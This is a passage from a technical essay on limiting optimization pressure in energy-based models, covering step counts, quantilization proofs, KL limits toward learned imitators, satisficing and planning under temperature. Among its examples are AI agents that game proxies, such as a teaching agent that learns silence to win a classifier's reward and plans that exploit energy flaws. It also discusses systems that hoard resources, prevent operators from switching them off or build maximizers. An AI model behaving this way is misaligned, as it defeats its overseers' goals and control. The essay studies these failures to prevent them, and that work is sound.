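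Du and Mordatch made this approach practical in 2019 with *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. They generated coherent images of 32 by 32 pixels by combining short Langevin runs with a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples so that later runs can continue from them. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2020), Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues found that when training had used chains that didn't converge, long runs produced samples very different from the training images. An energy function trained this way can produce good images after the number of steps used in training even if it doesn't describe the data well.

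Training raises the energy only where its own short chains reach, so a false low-energy region beyond them can survive training, and a longer chain at run time may reach it. Lee and colleagues note that the resulting bias is largest when the sampler fails to reach the model's low-energy regions. They add a training term that favours varied, low-energy samples, partly to prevent an energy landscape that the sampler can't descend.

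Their 2026 model handles extra steps better than the early ones did. They trained it with 40 steps and tested it with up to 120, on images of 256 by 256 pixels. They report the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier recognizes the images more clearly. At 40 steps the images still contained some noise. Using 60 steps improved both scores and gave the best FID, 3.82. Beyond that, the Inception Score kept rising while the FID got worse, because the images became sharper and more typical of their class but less varied.

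An operator who judged images one at a time would keep adding steps, because each image looks better, and would miss the loss of variety unless they also measured it. Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they raised the step size from 500 to 1,500 while keeping 40 steps and the same noise level. By the formula above, this change cuts the implied temperature to a third. A low implied temperature may also explain the effect of extra steps, if the long-run distribution is colder than the data and 40 steps are too few to reach it. Even 120 steps is a short run, so the result doesn't show where much longer chains would end up.

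### More steps for harder problems

In reasoning tasks, developers deliberately extend the run. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced IREM, which trains a network to assign an energy to every possible output of an algorithmic task. It then finds the answer by descending that energy, taking more steps for harder instances. Its successor, IRED, introduced in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024), learns a sequence of energy functions, from smooth to detailed, and descends each in turn. This resembles annealing, except that the energy function changes during the run instead of the temperature. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum reported that adapting the number of steps helped IRED solve Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training and find paths through larger graphs.

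These tasks suit strong optimization because anyone can check a Sudoku solution. The results don't show that more steps are safe for an energy that only approximates a goal.

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its system encodes a problem as a list of numbers, lowers a learned energy over 200 steps, and decodes the result into an answer. On logic problems, the energy fell steadily in all five plotted cases, but accuracy was about 56 per cent after descent, compared with about 95 per cent when the system decoded the initial encoding directly. The energy may not be the only cause, because the decoder may have worked poorly on the states that descent reached. Either way, falling energy did not indicate a better answer. On arithmetic problems, the energy stayed flat, so the 200 steps applied almost no pressure.

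The step count that gives the lowest energy can also be the most accurate. *An iterative energy-based multimodal transformer for joint retrieval of wheat soil moisture* (2026) uses satellite data to estimate soil moisture, leaf area and plant height. Among the step counts tested, eight gave both the lowest final energy and the best average fit to the measurements. The search adjusts only three numbers, so it has far fewer ways to go wrong than a search over text or images.

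### Extra steps and extra candidates in Energy-Based Transformers

Energy-Based Transformers (2025) can use more computation at run time in two ways. They can take more descent steps on one prediction, or they can refine several predictions from different random starts and keep the one with the lowest energy. The two methods apply different kinds of optimization pressure because only the second selects among valleys in the energy landscape.

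Gladstone and colleagues trained their models with only two or three steps because longer runs made training unstable. Using more steps at run time therefore exceeds the number used in training. To prepare the models for this, they varied the number and size of the steps during training, added Langevin noise and used a replay buffer. They then removed these techniques one at a time and tested the models on Dyck Languages, a benchmark that requires closing brackets in the right order. The table gives the percentage improvement in perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the correct next token a higher probability.

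| Training | Extra steps | Extra steps and candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No Langevin noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

With all the techniques, extra steps alone gave a 7.19 per cent improvement, and choosing among candidates added another 11.5 percentage points. Without variation in the step size, extra steps made predictions slightly worse. A model trained without noise gained the most from extra steps and nothing from extra candidates. One explanation is that noise in training makes the energy more reliable away from the main path of descent, which helps when comparing candidates that ended in different places. The value of an extra step therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained, and an operator can't infer it from the architecture.

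The paper's headline gain of up to 29 per cent comes from tests that used both extra steps and extra candidates, so it doesn't measure the effect of extra steps alone. The comparison model, a standard transformer, showed no gain because it does a fixed amount of computation per token. Gains were larger on text less like the training data. The models were also very small. The paper's text describes the tested version as the smallest, with about 6 million parameters, but its table of settings lists the one with about 49 million.

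Choosing the lowest-energy candidate revealed errors in the energy. In models with less training, choosing from ten candidates sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing from two, though this effect shrank with more training data. Gladstone and colleagues think the larger search had probably found an adversarial candidate, a poor prediction with low energy. This qualifies their claim that joining the generator and verifier in one model resolves adversarial problems. In another test, the benefit of choosing among five candidates grew from 4–8 per cent to 10–14 per cent during training, but only on the Dyck Languages benchmark. The paper extrapolates this growth to models trained on about a thousand times as much data, which is a long way to extend a trend seen on one benchmark.

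Some words also need more steps than others. The energy falls quickly for easily predicted words such as "the", but after the same number of steps it often hasn't settled for harder ones such as "fox". More steps can't fix a badly shaped energy function. When one caption fitted many different images, the models tended to produce blurry images, probably because training had merged separate energy minima into one.

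Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, trained their own Energy-Based Transformer with 191 million parameters and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. They found little benefit from extra inference steps.

| Steps | ARC-Easy, % correct | OpenBookQA, % correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
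| 1 | 52 | 26.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 55 | 26.6 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 53 | 25.6 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 51 | 27.2 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 55 | 26.6 | 3.07 |

Ten steps took nearly nine times as long as one, with no clear gain in accuracy. The ARC-Easy test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, and the OpenBookQA scores are barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This was not a replication, because Malloy and colleagues measured accuracy instead of perplexity, and raising the probability of the right answer doesn't change accuracy unless that answer becomes the most probable. Their result is still evidence against assuming that more steps will improve whatever a user cares about.

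### Deciding when to stop

A system can choose the number of steps for each input instead of using a fixed number. Malloy and colleagues tried this with a model of human decision-making that recalled results from 20 earlier questions and chose after each step whether to continue. On ARC-Easy, it stopped after an average of 2.7 steps and scored 58 per cent, against 55 for the best fixed count. But they had selected its settings from 450 combinations using the same evaluation questions, which would tend to inflate its score.

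A simpler rule stops when the candidate has nearly stopped moving or the gradient is small. This saves computation on easy inputs, but it removes the limit that early stopping placed on optimization pressure, because descent now runs to a local minimum for every input. The rule also suits descent better than sampling, because the noise in Langevin dynamics keeps the gradient from vanishing. For the quadratic energy in 1,000 dimensions at T = 0.25, the gradient's typical length stays near 16 however long the chain runs.

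Settling isn't proof of a right answer either. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, cite earlier reasoning models that settled on wrong answers, and they try to train this fault away. Their system lowers a learned energy over an internal state, from which it then decodes an answer. During training they measure r, the average relative change in that state over the last few steps, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

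score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

The threshold δ sets how small the movement must be to count as settled, and κ sets how sharply the score changes around δ. Training pushes the score towards 1 when the decoded answer is correct and towards 0 when it is wrong, so that the system settles only on correct answers. At run time, the system stops when the gradient falls below a threshold or the step budget runs out.

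Chen and colleagues report 99.9 per cent accuracy on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, with 345 times less computation at run time than the next-best model. They also varied the number and size of the steps in training so that the energy wouldn't depend on one schedule. The method needs known correct answers to learn where the search should settle. On tasks where people can't supply those answers, or on inputs unlike the training problems, the search may again settle at a state only because the energy is flat there.

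## Quantilization and other forms of mild optimization

Unlike the temperature or the step count, a quantilizer directly limits how much more likely a particular bad output can become. It samples from the best-ranked fraction q of the reference distribution, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. Jessica Taylor introduced the rule in a 2016 workshop paper, which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *New paper* (2015).

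Quantilization is a form of mild optimization, which aims to pursue a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme. Raising the temperature and cutting the number of inference steps serve the same aim but offer different guarantees.

### The rule and its two proofs

A quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Rank the candidates from lowest energy to highest.
2. Go down the ranking until the candidates so far have a total reference probability of q.
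3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

If the last candidate would take the total past q, the rule counts only enough of its probability to bring the total to q. At q = 1, the output follows the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, the output becomes the lowest-energy candidate that the reference distribution can produce.

Step 3 divides each reference probability by q, so no candidate y ends up with more than p0(y)/q. Now let c(y) be any cost that the energy leaves out, provided it is never negative. Multiplying the limit by c(y) and adding up over all candidates gives

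average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference

In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the reference, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof does not depend on the energy, so the limit holds even if the most harmful candidates are exactly those with the lowest energies.

The second result is that no other rule with the same cap achieves a lower average energy. Suppose a rule p also keeps every output within 1/q times its reference probability, and let m be the energy at which the quantilizer's selection stops. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so p's average energy minus the quantilizer's equals the sum over all candidates of

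(p(y) − quantilizer's probability of y) × (E(y) − m)

Where the energy is below m, the quantilizer gives each candidate the most probability the cap allows, so the first factor is zero or negative and the second is negative. Where the energy is above m, the quantilizer gives no probability, so neither factor is negative. Where the energy equals m, the second factor is zero. No term in the sum is therefore negative, so p cannot have a lower average energy than the quantilizer.

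To guarantee a limit on expected cost for every possible hidden cost, a designer must cap each output's probability at 1/q times its probability under the reference distribution. If a rule exceeded that cap for some output, a hidden cost on that output alone would break the guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that this defeats the common compromise of adding a penalty for unusual outputs to the energy and then returning the single best candidate. When candidates are continuous, any single candidate has a reference probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit, and the penalty protects only a system that samples its outputs.

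In the five-answer example, the energies are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the first answer has a true cost of 8. With q = 40 per cent, the quantilizer returns each of the first two answers half the time.

| q | Average energy | Average true cost | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 8.0 | 5 |

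The hidden cost (the true cost minus the energy) is 8 for the first answer and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1.6 under the reference. At q = 40 per cent, the guarantee limits the average hidden cost to 1.6/0.4 = 4. The actual average is exactly 4, because the mistaken answer falls within the best 40 per cent. Over-optimization still occurs as q shrinks, but the guarantee limits how bad it can get.

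### The comparison with temperature

In this example, Boltzmann sampling at T = 1 gives almost the same average energy as the 40 per cent quantilizer (0.51 against 0.50). Its KL divergence is lower (0.66 nats against 0.92), but its maximum ratio is higher (3.2 against 2.5), and so is its average true cost (5.7 against 4.5). The Boltzmann sampler concentrates on the single best-scoring answer, which here is the mistake, while the quantilizer treats all answers in the best fraction alike.

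Boltzmann sampling is the best rule under a KL limit, and the quantilizer is the best rule under a ratio limit. The ratio limit protects far better against rare disasters that have low energy, as the earlier table showed.

A quantilizer is also a Boltzmann sampler whose energy is a step, equal to 0 for the best fraction q of candidates and a constant C for the rest. The Boltzmann distribution approaches the quantilizer's as C/T grows. With q = 1 per cent, a step of 10T puts more than 99 per cent of samples in the best fraction, but a step of 4.6T puts only half of them there. Because it is flat on both sides, the step gives no direction to gradient descent or Langevin dynamics. Using gradients requires smoothing the step, which again gives some candidates on the same side of it more weight than others.

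### Clipping the energy

Designers who prefer to keep a temperature can restore a cap by limiting how low the energy may go. Let m now be the median energy under the reference distribution, and replace any energy below m − R by m − R. After this clipping, no candidate's weight exceeds exp(−(m − R)/T). At least half of the reference probability has energy m or lower, so the normalizing sum Z is at least ½ exp(−m/T). Dividing the largest possible weight by the smallest possible Z gives

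maximum ratio ≤ 2 exp(R/T)

The quantilizer's cost guarantee then holds with 2 exp(R/T) in place of 1/q. Capping this factor at 100 requires R to be at most 3.9T. An energy error deeper than R has no more effect than one of depth R, so clipping gives protection against deep errors that plain Boltzmann sampling mostly lacks.

The bound can be very loose. With normally distributed energies, T = 0.33 and R = 2.8, it allows a ratio of nearly 10,000, while the actual maximum is about 92. Estimating Z from reference draws gives the tighter figure, and the estimate is reliable here because clipping also limits how much any one draw can contribute. The clipped sampler reaches an average energy of −2.32 here, compared with −2.64 for a quantilizer with the same maximum ratio. Its average is higher because it grades the candidates by energy instead of giving all the best ones the full amount allowed.

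The median has to come from reference draws for each input, because a single fixed floor could be far below the median for one input and above it for another.

### Choosing among reference draws

A still simpler procedure gives a cap that depends on neither the energy nor the temperature. The system draws N candidates from the reference distribution, then picks one by any method at all. If a disastrous set of outputs has reference probability ε, the system can return a disaster only if at least one of the N draws is a disaster. When the draws are independent, the chance of that is

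1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

The same argument applies to each output, so the maximum ratio is at most N. This cap holds whether the system picks the lowest-energy output, as in best-of-N, picks by Boltzmann sampling at any temperature, or picks using a score that someone has deliberately corrupted.

Some systems keep drawing until a candidate reaches a target score, so N varies from run to run. If the decision to stop depends only on the draws already made, the expected number of disasters among the draws is ε times the expected number of draws. The cap is then the expected number of draws. If only one reference draw in a billion reaches the target, the cap is a billion and guarantees almost nothing.

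The procedure also gives a practical approximation to a quantilizer. The system draws N candidates, ranks them, and picks one at random from the best k. Each of those k has a 1/k chance of being picked, so the maximum ratio is at most N/k, or 100 when N = 1,000 and k = 10.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on using a language model as the reference distribution, argues that quantilization provides little optimization for the computation it requires. Selecting the best 1 per cent takes about 100 draws and gives about 6.6 bits of optimization. Each further bit doubles the number of draws, so 20 bits takes about a million. The post also argues that a quantilizer gains power only by losing safety at the same rate, so it has little advantage over the model it draws from. One reply was that quantilizers should be compared with systems that search freely. This seems the better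 comparison for energy-based systems, where the usual alternative to quantilization is gradient descent.

### Why gradient steps have no such cap

A selection rule can only return a candidate already sampled from the reference distribution, while a gradient step creates a new one that the distribution might almost never produce.

The quadratic energy in 1,000 dimensions shows how fast this happens. Suppose the starting candidates are drawn from the reference, a standard normal distribution, and count any candidate within 29 units of the minimum as a disaster. About one reference draw in 11,000 is a disaster. One descent step with η = 0.1 moves every candidate 10 per cent closer to the minimum, and about 80 per cent of candidates are then disasters. At the minimum, the step multiplies the probability density by more than 10^45.

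Clipping the energy doesn't fix this for descent. The gradient is zero below the floor, so candidates stop moving once they cross it, and many can pile up just inside the boundary, where few reference draws would fall. Langevin dynamics on a clipped energy approximately satisfies the cap, but only if it includes p0 in the update and runs long enough.

The N-fold argument still applies to systems that refine several candidates and keep the best, as the Energy-Based Transformers do, but with the output of one complete descent run as the reference. If testers have found that single runs fail at most once in 10,000 times, the best of five independent runs will fail at most five times in 10,000. This bound holds only for the number of steps the testers used.

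### Setting q from the reliability of the proxy

The guarantee also suggests how to choose q. If the hidden cost is never negative and averages k under the reference, then

average true cost ≤ average energy under the quantilizer + k/q

Shrinking q lowers the energy term and raises k/q. The best guarantee comes from adding candidates in order of increasing energy for as long as the next one's energy is below the current bound. In the five-answer example, k is 1.6. At q = 60 per cent the bound is 3.67, so adding the answer with energy 3 improves it. At 80 per cent the bound is 3.5, so adding the answer with energy 10 would make it worse. The best choice is therefore 80 per cent, as the table above also shows. Finding it required knowing only the average error, not which answer was wrong.

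The next table does the same for normally distributed energies with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Average hidden cost under the reference | Best q | Guaranteed average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | −0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | −1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | −2.72 |

A more reliable proxy therefore justifies more pressure. If even the best guarantee is worse than the known cost of doing nothing, the system has a reason not to act. Choosing q this way is more principled than picking it by intuition, but the energy must be in the same units as the true cost, which a quantilizer doesn't otherwise require. Someone must also estimate k, which is hard when disasters are rare. If one reference draw in a million is a disaster with a cost of ten million, those disasters add 10 to k, but a review of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss them.

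*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be faulty. It takes the threshold as given and lists how an agent could set its own threshold as an open problem.

Even with an accurate k, a quantilizer's performance depends heavily on how the errors in the energy are distributed. Suppose 98 per cent of the reference distribution is ordinary plans with energy 10, 1.9 per cent is honest and effective plans with energy 5, and 0.1 per cent is plans that exploit a flaw in the energy and have energy 0. With q = 50 per cent, about 96 per cent of the outputs are ordinary. With q = 2 per cent, 95 per cent are honest and 5 per cent are exploits. With q = 0.1 per cent, all of them are exploits. If there were no honest plans, no value of q would help, and the designer would need a better energy.

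Clipping helps in this example too. If the designer knows that an honest plan can reach an energy of 5 and treats anything lower as 5, the exploits tie with the honest plans. Only 5 per cent of outputs are then exploits, even at q = 0.1 per cent. The method depends on people knowing roughly what a good honest result would score. It also needs adjusting if the proxy becomes much less reliable at very low energies, because the best rule may then skip the top-ranked candidates, which no quantilizer does.

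### Errors that run in both directions

The proofs assume that the energy errs only by making outputs look too good. Carey drops this assumption, allowing hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. He keeps the condition that hidden costs average at most k under the reference, but varies how large individual errors can be.

| Possible errors in the energy | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Outputs may be far worse than they look, but better by at most c | A quantilizer |
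| Outputs may be far better than they look, but worse by at most c | The minimizer or the reference itself |
| Outputs may be far better or far worse | The reference itself |

In the first case, the limit on the average hidden cost rises from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = 1, c = 1 and q = 10 per cent, that is a rise from 10 to 19. In the second case, the minimizer's hidden cost is at most c, and the reference's average hidden cost is at most k. The better choice of the two is the one with the lower total true cost.

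These results follow because the cap limits how much more likely an output can become, but lets the quantilizer rule out any output outside the best fraction. Suppose an energy scores a pharmacist's actions by speed, and the reference is what pharmacists normally do. Pharmacists occasionally phone a doctor about a dangerous prescription. Those calls are slow, so a quantilizer drops them and loses their large hidden benefit, while the hidden harms of fast work remain. MIRI reports a related result from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

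A quantilizer therefore suits tasks where the main danger is an action that scores well without being good, and where ordinary behavior has few benefits that the energy function doesn't measure. In Carey's simulated games, quantilizers avoided the failures of reward maximizers but clearly beat plain imitation in only one of three games.

### What the reference distribution has to supply

All these caps are multiples of the reference distribution's rate of disaster. Consider a robot arm whose reference gives equal odds to every combination of motor commands. Raising the temperature or setting q to 1 makes the arm thrash at random, which is unsafe even though it technically counts as mild optimization. If one random command in 100 causes a collision, a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent only limits the chance of a collision to 100 per cent. If the reference instead comes from trained operators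 who cause a collision once in a million commands, the same q limits the chance to 0.01 per cent.

In planning, a quantilizer with a uniform reference distribution can still tend to choose plans that acquire resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes this kind of quantilizer among the decision rules it analyses. If most high-scoring plans begin by acquiring resources, a plan chosen uniformly from the best ones will usually begin that way too. Choosing at random helps only when the reference distribution makes such plans rare.

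MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. For text, a language model is an obvious way to approximate this. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting the model to write as a good person describing how they would carry out the task, and notes that it might portray someone who only believes they are good. Specifying that the person is also extremely capable would give stronger results but change the reference distribution. Earlier estimates of how often the model produces something dangerous would then no longer apply, so the quantilizer would cap the probability of danger only at a multiple of an unknown rate.

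*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It warns that an operator who can trade safety for performance by adjusting the optimization pressure may keep increasing it until something fails, and if that failure is a disaster, the operator learns the safe setting too late.

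### Staying close to a learned imitator

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the reference is a model trained to imitate trusted people. Developers who limit a system's KL divergence from such a model hope that this also keeps the system close to the people it imitates.

A small KL divergence from a good imitator of trusted people does not guarantee a small KL divergence from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A system that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

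The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a description of the people it imitates, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts human behaviour, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then maximizes the proxy. If the variant is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. No amount of data from before E can distinguish the two, so when E first happens, the imitator must give the maximizing behaviour a share of at least 2^−Δ. A system under a KL constraint can then switch to that behaviour, which adds at most 0.69Δ nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, and continue it without adding any more.

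If the switch takes 20 bits, for example, the penalty is about 14 nats. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

In another experiment, an agent played a teacher talking to a student, and the base version of the language model Mixtral served as both the reference and the student. The agent's reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

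With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which the base model also assigned high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent partly learned the same behavior. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent.

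Cohen and colleagues argue that this behaviour is too rare in real conversations to explain the result. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even that share of teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The base model seems to have assigned too high a probability to a simple pattern, and the agent exploited it. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and the ideal imitator in the theorem is not a practical algorithm.

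A quantilizer over complete courses of behaviour uses the same false probabilities but amplifies them less. If the imitator gives the 20-bit switch its minimum probability of about one in a million, a 1 per cent quantilizer raises that to at most 0.01 per cent, whereas a KL budget of 14 nats permits the switch every time. The protection disappears if q is as small as 2^−Δ, or if the imitator gives the bad behaviour a much higher probability.

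Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 10, 4 and 0 per cent, the imitator gives it zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the set includes a correct model of the people being imitated, no action gets more probability than they would give it. A KL limit or a quantilizer's ratio cap relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves.

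Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well. When disasters are possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using a small group of separately trained models, because the group might miss some plausible explanations. They also accept that the system would sometimes wait for human help, and that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

### Satisficing and the wider aim

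Satisficing is the older idea of accepting any option that meets a threshold, such as any route that takes under an hour. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of it. The threshold alone doesn't determine which acceptable option the system returns. For example, a program that searches for the lowest energy and then checks that the result meets the threshold is a satisficer, although it applies as much optimization pressure as a minimizer.

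If the satisficer instead draws from the reference until a candidate meets the threshold, it is exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the reference that qualifies. That share depends on the task, so a threshold that one draw in ten meets on an easy task might be met by only one in a billion on a hard one. The cap would then rise from 10 to a billion without anyone changing a setting. Setting q directly keeps the cap constant across tasks, though the quality of the result then varies.

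Critics of satisficing also point out that a system with a modest goal may still pursue it by extreme means. A factory system that has to make only 100 parts can raise its chance of success by stockpiling materials or by preventing its operators from switching it off. If the energy is the probability of failure, the system can always lower it slightly further. Setting a threshold, such as a 99 per cent chance of success, removes the incentive to go further, but the system may still use extreme means to reach it.

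Another objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would reliably meet the threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer has less reason to do so if building a maximizer is rare under the reference distribution. If the reference probability is one in 100,000 and q = 1 per cent, the chance that the quantilizer builds one is at most 0.1 per cent. This reply is weaker for tasks like software engineering, where people often write and run optimizers. *Embedded Agency* notes that quantilizers lack a tiling result, which would show that they choose successors that follow the same rule. There are limited results for satisficers on trusting one's future self.

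Mild optimization handles some kinds of proxy error better than others. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways a proxy fails under selection, including regressional and extremal failure. Regressional failure comes from ordinary noise, which makes the best-scoring candidate look better than it is. Better statistical estimates can correct for this without reducing optimization pressure. In extremal failure, the relation between proxy and goal breaks down at unusual values, where there is little data to correct the estimates. Limiting how far the optimizer departs from a reference helps mainly against extremal failure.

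Another approach makes the agent risk-averse by giving each further gain less value than the last. A comment in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organization, contrasts this with quantilization because a risk-averse agent can still maximize expected utility. Such an agent needs no reference distribution, but it has no ratio cap, so it could still choose a plan that looks safe and whose energy is wrongly estimated as low.

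The same comment calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem, and LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. That is too pessimistic for short outputs, since drawing 1,000 candidates and picking at random from the best ten takes only a few lines of code. It is fair for an agent that needs much stronger selection than sampling can practically provide, or for which nobody can supply a trustworthy reference distribution.

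## Applying the setting to plans of many steps

A plan is a candidate made of many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. An operator can limit optimization pressure on the whole plan or on each action separately, and the same number sets a very different limit in each case. Chance also affects how a plan turns out, and careless tempering makes the planner act as if it could control chance.

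### The energy of a plan

Dai and Du write the energy of a plan as a sum of four terms:

- **Dynamics:** minus the log probability of each change of state, given the action taken.
- **Habitual behaviour:** minus the log probability that the reference policy, for instance a model of human drivers, would take each action.
- **Costs:** the cost of each step, such as fuel or closeness to an obstacle, divided by T.
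- **Goal:** a cost on the final state, such as its distance from the destination, also divided by T.

The first two terms make up the reference distribution p0 over plans, and the last two make up the task energy. An engineer can add an obstacle or destination as a new term without retraining the other terms.

As before, p0 has to stay outside the tempering, so that lowering T strengthens only the costs and the goal. If a program applies a temperature of 0.5 to the whole sum, it gives an accident with a true probability of 10 per cent a probability of only 1.2 per cent, before counting the accident's cost.

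The pressure at a given temperature also grows with the length of the plan. When the steps are similar and independent, the variance of the plan's energy grows in proportion to their number, and so does the KL divergence, by the earlier approximation for high temperatures. If the plan becomes twice as long, T must rise by about 41 per cent to keep the KL divergence the same.

### Limits on plans and limits on actions

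A quantilizer that samples from the best 10 per cent of whole plans makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as it is under the reference. If it instead samples from the best 10 per cent of actions at each of ten steps, the factors multiply, and a plan can become 10 billion (10^10) times as likely. The KL divergence from the reference rises from 2.3 to 23 nats.

The table assumes ten independent steps, each with a normally distributed energy of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

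| Rule | Largest ratio for a whole plan | Average energy of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of whole plans | 10 | −5.5 |
| Best 10% of actions at every step | 10 billion | −17.5 |
| Best 79% of actions at every step | 10 | −3.6 |

The first and last rules have the same cap, but choosing among whole plans gives a lower energy because a very good step can make up for a poor one. However, choosing step by step takes far less computation. Ten draws at each of ten steps make 100 draws, whereas selecting one plan in 10 billion takes about 10 billion draws of whole plans.

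Whether a limit on each action is enough depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose a single action causes the harm, and the reference takes such an action with a probability of at most one in a million in any state the system can reach. A cap of 10 on each action then keeps the risk to at most one in 100,000 per step. But the harm may instead come from ten actions in a row, each harmless alone, with low energy and a reference probability of 10 per cent. The reference produces the full sequence once in 10 billion runs on average. If the best 10 per cent of actions at each step are exactly those actions, the stepwise rule produces the sequence every time, while the limit on whole plans keeps its probability to at most one in a billion.

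### Tempering a plan assumes luck

A planner chooses its actions but not their consequences. The Boltzmann distribution over whole plans, however, reweights the random events as well as the actions.

Suppose a planner can take a sure reward of 1 or a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 1 per cent. The reference gives each choice a probability of one half, and T = 1. With reward as negative energy, the weights are

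sure reward: ½ × e^1 = 1.36

lottery: ½ × (0.01 × e^10 + 0.99 × e^0) = 110.6

The tempered distribution therefore gives the lottery a probability of 99 per cent, although the lottery's mean reward is 0.1. The average reward computed under the distribution is 9.85, because nearly all its probability goes to winning tickets. Someone who chooses the lottery with that probability actually receives 0.11 on average.

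To avoid this, a planner can keep the true odds fixed and apply the temperature only to its choice of action. Each choice then gets a weight based on its mean reward, e^1 for the sure reward and e^0.1 for the lottery, so the planner picks the sure reward 71 per cent of the time. As T falls towards zero, the corrected planner becomes almost certain to pick the sure reward, while the uncorrected one becomes almost certain to pick the lottery.

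The same mistake hides disasters. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of a loss L. In the uncorrected calculation its effective cost is

−T log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(−L/T))

This never exceeds about 0.01T, however large L is. At T = 1, a loss of 1,000 should count as an average loss of 10 but counts as 0.01, and it counts for even less at lower temperatures.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns of this behaviour, in which an agent may accept extreme risks for any non-zero chance of a high reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says the hidden assumption is that the next state will "conspire" to produce good outcomes. Both use the correction above, fixing the dynamics and varying only the policy.

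Dai and Du note that the two calculations agree when the dynamics are deterministic, as most planners assume. A planner with a stochastic world model can avoid the problem by averaging each action sequence's cost over many simulated futures before applying the exponential. They also note that training can introduce the mistake, because a model that imitates recorded behaviour with high returns will copy gamblers who happened to win.

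### How planners set the pressure

Three kinds of planner are common, and each has its own setting for optimization pressure.

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses a temperature T to weight candidate plans. The planner adds random noise to its current plan to make a few hundred or thousand variants, and a model predicts the cost of each. The planner weights each variant by exp(−cost/T) and takes the weighted average as its new plan. It then carries out the first action and keeps the rest as the starting point for the next search. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that the method needs no gradients, so it can handle abrupt penalties for hitting an obstacle.

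Published temperatures vary widely because costs have different scales. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses 0.5. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) uses 64 on most of its tasks but 4 on PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. *Learning to Guide* (2019) sets the temperature to a fixed number times the standard deviation of the sampled costs. This removes the dependence on units, but any such rescaling also amplifies differences that are only noise.

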